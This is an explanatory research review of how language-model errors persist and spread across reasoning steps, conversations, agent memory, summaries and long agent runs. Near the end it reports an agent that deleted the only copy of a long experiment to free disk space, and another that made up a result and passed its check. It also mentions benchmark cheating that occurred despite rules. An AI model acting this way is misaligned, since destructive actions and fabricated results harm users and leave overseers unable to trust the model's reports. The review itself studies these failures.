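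In the Game of 24, a rejected solution can still influence a model's later attempts. Each proposed solution is a short calculation, so the researchers could draw it as a tree and compare two solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Attempts the models made after seeing a wrong solution were closer to it than attempts they made from scratch. The models seem to keep searching near the wrong solution. Believing it is unlikely to be the main problem, since a little arithmetic is enough to check it.

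This can undermine systems in which a model repeatedly revises its own work. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when the model reread its latest attempt before each new one. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily raised its accuracy.

The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are more encouraging. Across the four mathematics sets, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were nearly perfect to begin with, so there were few uncertain problems where a wrong solution could change the result. On HMMT 2024, though, GPT-5's score had plenty of room to fall and did not. The sets contained only 10 to 21 problems each, and Cheng and colleagues did not test these two models on the other kinds of task because of the cost.

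### Questions that arrive in pieces

In real conversations, a model may answer before the user has said everything. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces and has a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say 3 hours. The user then adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer 5 hours.

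"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance was 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into one message lowered performance by only about 5%, so splitting the instruction lost little information.

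The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. This fits the idea about the same question, because every early attempt addresses the problem the user still wants solved. Laban and colleagues point out that the reasoning models wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions, and that a model can later confuse its own assumptions with the user's requirements.

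The clearest evidence that earlier text does harm comes from a version in which the user repeated every piece in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message, new conversation | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces repeated | 76.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, the model ends up with the same information, but it scores 14 points lower after the long conversation. The wrong attempts are probably part of the reason, and Laban and colleagues list reliance on them as one of four causes. But the conversation also contained long replies and guesses about what the user wanted, and the test can't separate their effects from those of the wrong answers. Users can get around the problem by collecting their requirements and pasting them into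 a new conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the loss comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than from unreliable models. They report that a method aimed at this gap reduces the loss substantially. Misunderstanding probably explains much of the fall to 59.1, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 14-point loss that remains after the user has spelled everything out.

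Long contexts may also weaken the checking that makes thinking useful. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models given extra context wrote shorter reasoning, with fewer checks of their own work. Telling models to check everything again improved accuracy, but it helped more without the extra context.

Even without such distractions, thinking does not help equally with every task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on problems where step-by-step work helps, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper treats as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often.

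### Training models to resist wrong answers

Nam and colleagues tried to reduce copying in three small open models by adding wrong answers to the conversations used in reinforcement learning, while still rewarding only right answers. These models' accuracy was higher than that of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 43% when the test conversation contained the model's earlier wrong answers and by 60% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

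These gains are relative and vary widely. With three earlier wrong answers in context, Gemma-2-2B's average on social reasoning rose from 25% to 63%, while Qwen3-4B's average on logical reasoning stayed at about 58%.

Some of the gain may come from learning to avoid whatever answer appears in the conversation. With three earlier wrong answers in the conversation, the training raised Gemma-2-2B's score on GPQA from 4% to 34%. The untrained model had scored 14% without any wrong answers. Each question has four options, so a model that ruled out the one shown and guessed among the other three would score 33%. This habit would reduce accuracy whenever the earlier answer was right.

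The training also helped much less with mistakes that the models made themselves during the test. When the models answered the same question three times with their earlier answers in context, the two kinds of reinforcement learning differed by less than 2 points in five of six comparisons. Nam and colleagues explain that a model in this situation has to resist its earlier answer and also solve a question it has already failed. Their training addresses only the first of these problems.

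Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding a mistake in a solution. When the model was shown one wrong solution, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it achieved when shown none. On AIME 2025, the gain was only 2 points. The model also became worse at using correct solutions, which is a disadvantage in any system that passes work from one step to the next.

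*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a model's behaviour with the complete instruction to train the same model to handle the instruction in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Models that generate text one token at a time therefore do not inevitably get lost in a conversation. However, the training covers incomplete instructions, and a model that has learned to wait for missing details could still copy a wrong answer it has already given.

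## Experiments with errors stored in an agent's memory

A wrong answer usually does no further harm after the conversation ends, but if an agent saves it to memory, it can affect the agent's answers to later questions on very different topics.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, divide the working of such a memory into four stages:

1. **Write.** A model turns part of a conversation into a short record.
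2. **Update.** The model merges the new record with an older one or adds it to the store.
3. **Retrieve.** When a question arrives, a search program selects the records that seem most relevant.
4. **Answer.** The model answers from those records.

Errors can enter at every stage. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the write stage. In one, a user who used to dislike parrots is now fascinated by them, but the system stores "dislikes parrots". In the other, the assistant gets the name of a user's friend wrong, and the system stores the wrong name even though the user then gives the right one. At the update stage, a system may still list a user's health as "good" after the user has reported that it is now poor. Retrieval can miss the record that the question needs, and the model can misread a correct record when it answers. Chen and colleagues scored writing, updating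 and answering separately in several commercial and open memory systems, and found that errors built up in the first two stages and then passed into the answers.

A stored error is harder to notice than one in a chain of thought. Suppose an agent that manages the bakery's stock subtracts 45 from 72 incorrectly and saves the record "37 rolls left after the morning". The record leaves out the 72 and the 45, which the chain of thought included, so the model cannot redo the subtraction. The record also doesn't show whether 37 came from a count, a calculation or a guess. If the next question is how many rolls to bake tomorrow, the model has no reason to check the number. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes agents that assume their memory is accurate.

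### Planting errors in the records

Jiang and colleagues used Mem-Gallery, a set of long conversations with text and photographs. They began with the natural failures of a system built on a model with 4 billion parameters. For each failure, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became right. They traced 394 of the 467 failures to a stage. Of these, 34% came from retrieval, 18% from writing, 10% from updating and 38% from answering.

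The researchers then planted errors, using a larger model and only questions it had answered correctly. A *distortion* put a plausible wrong value into a record, and an *omission* removed the fact needed to answer the question. They kept a distortion only if the altered records, read alone, led the model to the wrong value, so these errors were critical by design. They replayed the rest of the conversation, including all later updates, and asked the question again. Because replaying a conversation can change an answer by chance, they also ran a control that only reordered the sentences of the same records.

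| Planted error | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| Omission | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| Fact lost in an update | 11 | 45% | 0% |
| Image content left out | 12 | 50% | 0% |
| Image described wrongly | 12 | 33% | 0% |
| Needed record not retrieved | 289 | 45% | (none) |
| Distracting records retrieved | 320 | 8% | 8% |

Distortions in the stored records raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers quoted the altered record as evidence. In one example, a record labels a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. When asked for the frangipani photographs, the agent returns the wallflower and cites the record. Checking the answer only against that record would not reveal the error.

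Jiang and colleagues added two distracting records, which resembled the question without containing the answer. Their unusual control instead added two records that resembled the question as little as possible. The failure rates were equal, so similar records did no more damage than dissimilar ones, but adding any two records may still account for some of the 8%.

The figures for updates and images come from 11 or 12 cases each, too few to rank these errors against the others. One model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, ran the memory, wrote the errors and judged the answers. The researchers planted one error at a time, so the results do not cover a wrong value that has spread to several records.

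### When the right answer survives elsewhere

The errors did much more damage when the memory contained no other evidence for the right answer. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when there was no such evidence (75 cases), and by 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer (58 cases). Omissions raised it by 59 and 5 points, respectively.

Jiang and colleagues sorted the cases in a way that exaggerates this contrast. Before the replay, they put the altered records among those the system would normally retrieve and asked the question. If the answer was still right, they concluded that other evidence was available. The sorting itself therefore makes the groups differ in how well the system copes with the error, and it would also count a correct guess as a case with other evidence. A better test would add a correct record to a random half of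 the cases.

The explanation is still plausible. In Serval's counting task and in *Fragile Thoughts*, which did control what the model could see, models also handled a false value much better when the text contained the true one.

### Asking the agent to find its own error

Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of the distortion cases it was asked to diagnose. When told that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record it had cited appeared to support the answer.

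In the repair method from *MemDoctor*, the model lists the facts that the question requires and looks for each one in the retrieved records, then in records that the search did not return, then in earlier versions of the records. If a fact is in none of these, or is wrong in all of them, the model rewrites the record from the original conversation. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this method raised accuracy on Mem-Gallery from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. The model can rewrite a record only if the system has kept the original conversation. It may also never reach that step if every version of the record has the same wrong value.

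### Errors that return through memory or through the user

An assistant's mistake can also come back by way of the user. Suppose an assistant wrongly states that a team has chosen Thursday for a meeting. The memory may store "Thursday", and the user may ask what to prepare by Thursday. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these two paths by running four versions of each conversation:

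| Version | Reply used to update the memory | Reply used to produce the user's next question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | Correct |
| Memory path only | False | Correct |
| Question path only | Correct | False |
| Both paths | False | False |

Xiao and colleagues built 144 conversations of 15 turns, with a language model playing the user, and placed the error in the third turn. Each version then continued independently. They measured the effect of the memory path as the difference between the "memory path only" and clean versions, and measured the effect of the question path in the same way. They kept only the conversations in which the false reply had put the error into memory, 125 for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B, so the study cannot show how often a memory system stores an error.

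One turn after the error, Qwen's ordinary replies contained it 58 percentage points more often when both paths were false than in the clean version. After twelve turns, the difference was 4 points. The error lasted longer in the memory itself and in answers to direct questions about the false fact, so it can remain after a user stops seeing it. For both models, the memory path generally had the stronger effect on these longer-lasting traces.

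Xiao and colleagues then tested repairs on Qwen, shortly before the third turn after the error. They measured how much more often direct questions brought out the error than in the clean version, averaged over the remaining turns:

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
| Conversation restored | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory restored | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
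| Both restored | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

A user who corrects the assistant in conversation may therefore leave most of the problem in place if the correction never reaches the memory. But the remaining effect was fairly small even without repair. The researchers also knew exactly what was false, whereas outside an experiment someone has to find the error before correcting it.

Whether the error lasted also depended on the type of memory. It gradually disappeared when the model rewrote its whole memory as a summary after each turn, but stayed when the system stored each turn as a separate entry. This comparison covers only whether the error was present in memory, and a stored error does no harm if the search never retrieves it.

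### Copying past work

Many agents store whole runs (the task, their actions and the result) and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. The agent might then store the new run as well. This is similar to self-conditioning, except that the errors come from earlier tasks.

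The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One of them answered questions about health records and started with 100 stored examples. It got 16.9% of the questions right when this memory stayed fixed, 13.0% when it also stored every run, and 38.9% when it stored only runs with the correct answer. Selecting those runs requires an answer key, which an agent in real use would not have. When a language model judged which runs to store, accuracy on the health records was 31.4%. On a driving task, however, the agent did worse with this filter (37.0%) than with the fixed memory (40.5%).

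### Rules that lead back to themselves

Agents can also store general rules drawn from their runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a false rule might come back after someone deletes it. For example, a hypothetical household agent fails to find an egg in one refrigerator and writes the rule "do not look for eggs in the refrigerator". It follows the rule in its next ten tasks, so its records now contain ten searches in which no egg came from a refrigerator. A model that reads these records for lessons may write the same rule again without having seen the original.

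The evidence that harmful rules in an agent's memory lead it to store more harmful rules is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule. In most of six settings, new rules were flagged more often if they came from runs that had used a flagged rule. But difficult tasks could cause both the old and new rules to be flagged, and the paper does not give the number of rules in each group.

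Their remedy is to keep the records of past runs but not the rules. For each new task, the agent either uses the records directly or writes guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. This table compares discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
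| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the full method succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only its runs and 49.0% for one that stored only rules.

Guidance written for the task at hand may fit it better than a rule written for another task, so false rules need not be the reason. In one test on the shopping tasks, Wang and colleagues gave their agent a permanent set of rules that GPT-5.5 had screened, and its success rate fell from 56% to 44%. In another test, on 30 tasks with simulated apps, the agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task, so the wrong rules didn't help there but did little harm.

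Repeatedly rewriting stored lessons can make them worse, even when the experience behind them is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 revised its stored lessons after each of 19 visual puzzles, with the correct solutions supplied. It had solved all 19 without a memory, but after ten rounds of revision it solved about 53%. In a larger and probably more reliable test, with 33 puzzles and ten repetitions, average accuracy fell less, from 58.5% without a memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

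To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted how the model could update its memory. Accuracy was 43% when the model rewrote old lessons, 50% when it could only add new ones, and 70% when it also could not see the old ones while writing. It was 77% when the memory kept raw solutions instead of lessons. Old lessons evidently distorted new ones, much as a false step can cause errors in later steps.

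Stronger models had the same problem to varying degrees. Over 400 steps of managing its own memory, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it scored with no memory. Measuring from the peak exaggerates these declines a little, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

### Summaries of long histories

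*Compaction*, which replaces an agent's long history with a summary, poses similar risks within a single task. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent cannot detect errors in the summary from the summary alone.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that widely used agent systems give to the summarising model. Of these, 21 instruct the model to include decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The agent then cannot distinguish what happened from what the summarising model inferred. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend had not asked for.

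Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Luna back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs and other results from the environment supported 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and had no bearing on the other 22. Because the researchers started from failed runs, they cannot say how often an agent follows such an entry without harm.

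They also report that up to 68% of the to-do items in the summaries were unsupported, compared with 3% of exact identifiers such as names and numbers. The unsupported to-do items were not necessarily false, because a sensible plan seldom appears in a tool's output and the user's original instructions did not count as support. Better evidence that unsupported entries did harm is that removing them raised the share of tasks the agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark.

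Summaries can also affect an agent without stating anything false. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the next actions agents choose when given a full history with those they choose when given a summary of it. It reports that summarising weakens the influence of recent events.

Compaction, which replaces an agent's accumulated text with a summary, often makes little difference to scores on long programming and research tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how much text could accumulate before it was summarized, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about equally well at every limit. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at the higher ones on a test of reproducing research papers. Salle and colleagues argue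 that compaction does little harm on these tasks because the agent's work is saved in files, which it can reread.

Information that existed only in the conversation had no such backup. One benchmark included three rules against cheating. On average, about one of them was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. This did not explain the cheating that occurred, which began before the first summary. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work. A coding agent can open its program to see what it has built, but it can't learn from the program that the user wanted one folder left alone.

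## Errors that arise unprompted in reasoning traces and agents' work

A model may handle errors planted by experimenters differently from its own. To study the mistakes models actually make, researchers can collect ordinary output, have people mark the mistakes in it, and record how each case ended. But they usually have no version of the same case without the mistake, so it is harder to tell how the mistake affected the outcome.

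### Right answers with a false step on the way

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied errors in solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark on which current models still fail many questions. They kept text-only questions that had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 of these in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions.

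Each solution had two labels, one for whether its answer was right and one for the first step, if any, that contained a false claim. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count as an error, but a false claim made while trying it did. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, two language models labelled all of them by debating each other. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

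In the end, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error. So 22% of the 107 solutions with an error still reached the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these 24 by how the error related to the answer:

- In eight, the model made the error in an exploratory passage or repaired it before the conclusion. One question asked for the largest possible Choi rank, the number of operators needed to describe a quantum process. The model claimed that the rank is 1 in a certain case, calculated several steps later that it is d, the dimension of the system, and went back to the correct bound.
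- In seven, the false claim concerned something the question did not ask about. In a problem about a wave passing through a slab whose properties change over time, the model wrongly gave the outgoing wave a fixed wavelength. This affects the wave's phase, but the question asked only for its amplitude.
- In seven, a numerical or algebraic slip did not change the result. One model put the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, into both halves of a formula. Multiplying the halves together cancelled it.
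- In two, the model had no valid argument for its answer. One question asked whether a certain property of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model said "down" because the amplitude of a vibration falls. The question was about the resonance frequency, which happens to fall too. The other question asked how many values in a list lie below 14. The model wrongly took two of them to be equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so its count was still right.

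The false side claims are peripheral errors. The harmless slips resemble the bakery's 37 rolls when the question is only whether the baker can fill at least three bags. In these 14 solutions, the model could reach the right answer without detecting the error, and in two more it did so by luck. So at most eight of the 24 solutions are evidence that models recover from their own errors. The scheme also has no category for silent bypass, which was very common in some experiments with planted errors. Any solution in which the model dropped a false claim without comment is probably among the eight.

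A sample of 24 supports only rough conclusions. Eight of 24 is a third, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 18% to 53%. For the lucky answers, the range is about 2% to 26%. The labels are uncertain too. The physicists and the language models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle a label in 16 of the 24.

The way the sample was selected matters even more than its size. An error that leaves the answer unchanged is more likely to appear in a solution with a right answer, and Yeadon and colleagues did not classify the 83 solutions with wrong answers in the same way. The 24 cases show that natural errors in strong models can fail to affect the final answer in several ways, but they don't show how often a model repairs an error that would otherwise have made its answer wrong.

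### Harder problems and flawed right answers

An older and larger study looked only at mathematics. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions from twelve open models and had experts with doctoral-level training mark the earliest wrong step. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on the label, and discarded about 30%. This table shows how many right answers came with a wrong step, with the physics study added for comparison:

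| Problems | Right answers examined | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |
| Physics, Yeadon and colleagues | 154 | 15.6% |

For the mathematics problems, the table gives the share of right answers that contain errors, so it doesn't show whether an error is more likely to end in a right answer on harder problems. Suppose the models solve 90% of GSM8K and 30% of Omni-MATH (both figures are invented), and every wrong answer comes from an error. Out of 1,000 GSM8K solutions, about 32 would contain an error but have a right answer, and 100 would have a wrong answer, so 24% of the flawed solutions would end correctly. For Omni-MATH the numbers would be 155 and 700, which gives 18%. Flawed solutions with right answers would be about five times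 as common on Omni-MATH, even though each flawed solution would be slightly less likely to end correctly.

Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers before the experts labelled them, so calculating the real figure from their data also requires each model's accuracy.

The studies defined errors differently, so the lower figure for physics does not show that newer models make fewer reasoning errors. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing condition or justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false just because the model had not proved it. Some of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

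### Unfaithful steps that are true

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models answer questions by reasoning step by step from a supplied text. Some questions required linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, while others came from logic exams. Annotators called a step faithful if the text supported all its claims or if the step followed logically from the text. Among solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

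This figure counts some true steps as errors, so it does not measure how often false steps leave the final answer unaffected. In one case, the question asked for the main airport of the city where a footballer's team was based. Qwen3.5-27B wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true and led to the right airport. The annotators marked the step unfaithful because none of the passages mentioned it. In the half of the test that used Wikipedia passages, 46% of the errors were classed as unsupported claims, a category that includes both invention and outside knowledge.

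A faithful step can also be false. If a supplied passage gave Vienna's population as four million, a step repeating that figure would be faithful to the passage, and a step giving the true figure would not.

Other unfaithful steps in the set were real mistakes. One passage stated the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. It then called a man guilty of fraud for selling a faulty bicycle whose condition he knew very little about, and the question was what was wrong with this reasoning. Qwen3-8B first wrote that the case fitted the principle. In its next step it went back to the passage, wrote that knowing little about the bicycle is not the same as knowing it was defective, and chose the right option. Pham and colleagues call this self-correction, but the model never wrote that its first step was wrong, so it is a silent bypass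 under the stricter definition above.

The choice of test set also limits what can be concluded from the 49.5%. Pham and colleagues picked solutions whose labels three language models had disagreed on, so the set probably contains few blatant errors. The logic questions were multiple choice, so a model could reason badly and still guess the right option.

### Why later statements are less accurate

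A biography has no single final answer, so the question is whether one false statement leads to others. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each text into short statements and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 42% of InstructGPT's statements, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. For all three systems, statements were less accurate towards the end of the biographies.

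Min and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that biographies begin with facts that appear often in training data, such as nationality and profession, and move on to obscure ones. The other is that early errors may cause later ones.

The annotators' labels show that the second process occurred. They marked a statement irrelevant if it did not belong in the biography. About 14% of InstructGPT's statements and 10% of ChatGPT's were irrelevant, and nearly all of these depended on an earlier statement that Wikipedia did not support. For example, a biography might wrongly say that someone appeared in a film and then describe the film. Such errors are inherited, and because they must come after the statements they depend on, they contribute to the decline.

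In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently true statements come before false ones in model-written biographies. For each biography, they found the point that best separates the two, then averaged the share of true statements before it and the share of false statements after it. If 88% of the statements before the point are true and 78% of those after it are false, the score is 0.83. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78. Choosing the best point inflates the score even when statements are randomly ordered, but a test that shuffled the statements still found significant ordering in more than 40% of the biographies.

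One of their examples looks like an induced error. The model correctly wrote that the Queen of Thailand is a former flight attendant, then used the same form to call her a former actress, model, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. None of these claims depends on another, but each continues the pattern.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the explanations on GPT-4o. The accuracy of its biographies fell from 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. They ran three experiments:

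1. They made the opening sentence false, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The second sentence was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.0% after the original opening. Over all the later sentences, accuracy was slightly higher after the false opening.
2. They had the model write 100 to 500 words on one part of a life before a passage of fixed length about the person's career. The accuracy of the career passage hardly changed, so length alone was not the cause.
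3. They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. The third experiment supports this explanation, which could account for much of a four-point decline. The first experiment is weaker evidence against propagation because little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A false profession would have been a better test because much of the later text would have to fit it. GPT-4o also made far fewer errors than the 2023 models, so fewer could propagate.

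### First mistakes in agents' runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of labelled agent runs. It covers 2,518 runs by many models: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on repairs to real software and 102 on biological data analysis. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something that the evidence available at that point showed was wrong, and that led away from a solution.

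After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. These rates depend on the collection's mix of easy and hard tasks and of strong and weak agents, so they don't describe any particular agent.

Recovery depended more on the kind of task than on the software that ran the agent. Agents repairing software seldom noticed their mistakes but often recovered, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents working in a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. In the memory experiments, models likewise did better when the right information was still available somewhere. Running a test can give an agent such information even if all its notes are wrong.

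Rahman and colleagues also report that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, which they describe as an error spreading. Some of these errors must be inherited from earlier ones, because an agent that has chosen a wrong plan will take several steps to carry it out, and annotators can mark each step wrong. Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule in the running-total task excluded inherited errors, so the two results are not comparable.

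A large ratio can arise even when no error causes another. Suppose that agents err on 1% of steps in 95% of runs and on 60% of steps in the other 5%, with errors independent within each run. A wrong step makes it more likely that the run is one of the error-prone ones, so the next step is about 20 times as likely to be wrong as after a right step. Separating the effect of an earlier error from differences between runs would require restarting runs from just before the mistake.

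Invalid actions were the most common mistake, but most of them followed from an earlier error. The original mistakes were mainly in reasoning and planning. A language model classified mistakes as original or as consequences of earlier ones, and its labels matched another model's only moderately well.

### Errors that the score does not register

Two of the runs passed their benchmark's final check despite serious errors. In one, the disk filled up while an agent was building software. The agent treated the largest directory it could find as expendable and deleted it, along with the only copy of a long-running experiment. Nothing it did later could have undone the deletion. In the other, the agent made up a result that it should have computed, and it passed the check.

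The first of these errors meets the definition of washing out because the task's output was correct, but it caused damage outside the output. A study that checked only final answers would count this run as harmless.

Individual cases like these show what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. People publish them because they are striking, and rarely write up an error that an agent fixed two steps later.

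### What annotators mean by the mistake

Studies of failed runs disagree about which step to blame. Suppose a coding agent misreads a bug report at step 3, writes the wrong fix at step 20 and dismisses a failing test at step 25. Correcting any one of these mistakes might have saved the run.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure from its decisive step. The origin is the earliest problem that led to the failure, and the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided it. In one example, the origin is step 3, but annotators could reasonably choose step 20 as the decisive step. Of the study's 95 failed runs, 40 originated in a decision by the agent.

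*AgentRx* (2026) first marks every failure, including those the agent recovers from, then looks for the earliest one from which it does not recover. The labelling prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells a language model that steps 1 to 3 are often normal exploration, and not to blame them unless they clearly introduce the root cause. A labeller following this prompt might pass over the misreading at step 3 and choose the fix. Any finding about how early agents go wrong therefore depends partly on such instructions.

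It is harder to find the error that caused a failure when several agents work together, because an agent can act sensibly on bad information from another. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method matched the experts on the agent in 53.5% of cases and on the step in 14.2%.

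Some of the gap may be due to the labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement among three experienced annotators was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as legitimate, because annotators can have different ideas of how the agents should have proceeded. It records the share of annotators who blamed each step instead of forcing a consensus.

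A set of failed runs cannot show how often errors reach the final answer, even if every error is labeled correctly, because it leaves out the runs that made the same mistakes and recovered.

### Restarting failed runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) supplied part of the missing comparison in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They rebuilt the exact state of a failed run after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times, much as Bachmann and colleagues did with chains of thought. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V, the agent's chance of succeeding from that point in its remaining steps.

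Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs in which the agent, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They chose tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts, and ran 15,576 continuations. In one run, on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent ran an ordinary file search at step 6 and began looking at the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. The agent had not yet changed any code, and it kept its wrong diagnosis until the run failed.

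The most damaging step usually came early in a run. The median was 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs the step came no later than the agent's first edit.

Four language models also marked the first mistake in each run, following the instructions from Rahman and colleagues' study. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where it fell most. The two newest models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps the researchers tested from those the annotator had marked.

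Some of these results have simple explanations. Of the 162 steps that the four models marked, 43 came after success was already very unlikely, so they could not lower the chance of success much further. Each estimate around a marked step could also rest on as few as 16 continuations. Chance alone can easily shift the difference between two such estimates by 18 points, which is enough to hide a small loss. Large losses were rare, however, and only four of 95 different marked steps lowered the estimated chance of success by 20 points or more.

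A fall in V does not prove that the agent wrote something false. V reaches zero by the end of every failed run, so it must fall somewhere, even if the agent only made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Later restarts also had fewer steps left, which could lower V, and 31% of all continuations ran out of steps. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a smaller model from the same family and found much the same pattern in the labels, but nobody has repeated it with a frontier agent.

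In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total drop in the agent's chance of success. The chance fell over many steps, so annotators asked to identify the one mistake that caused such a failure have to choose one even though there may be no such mistake.

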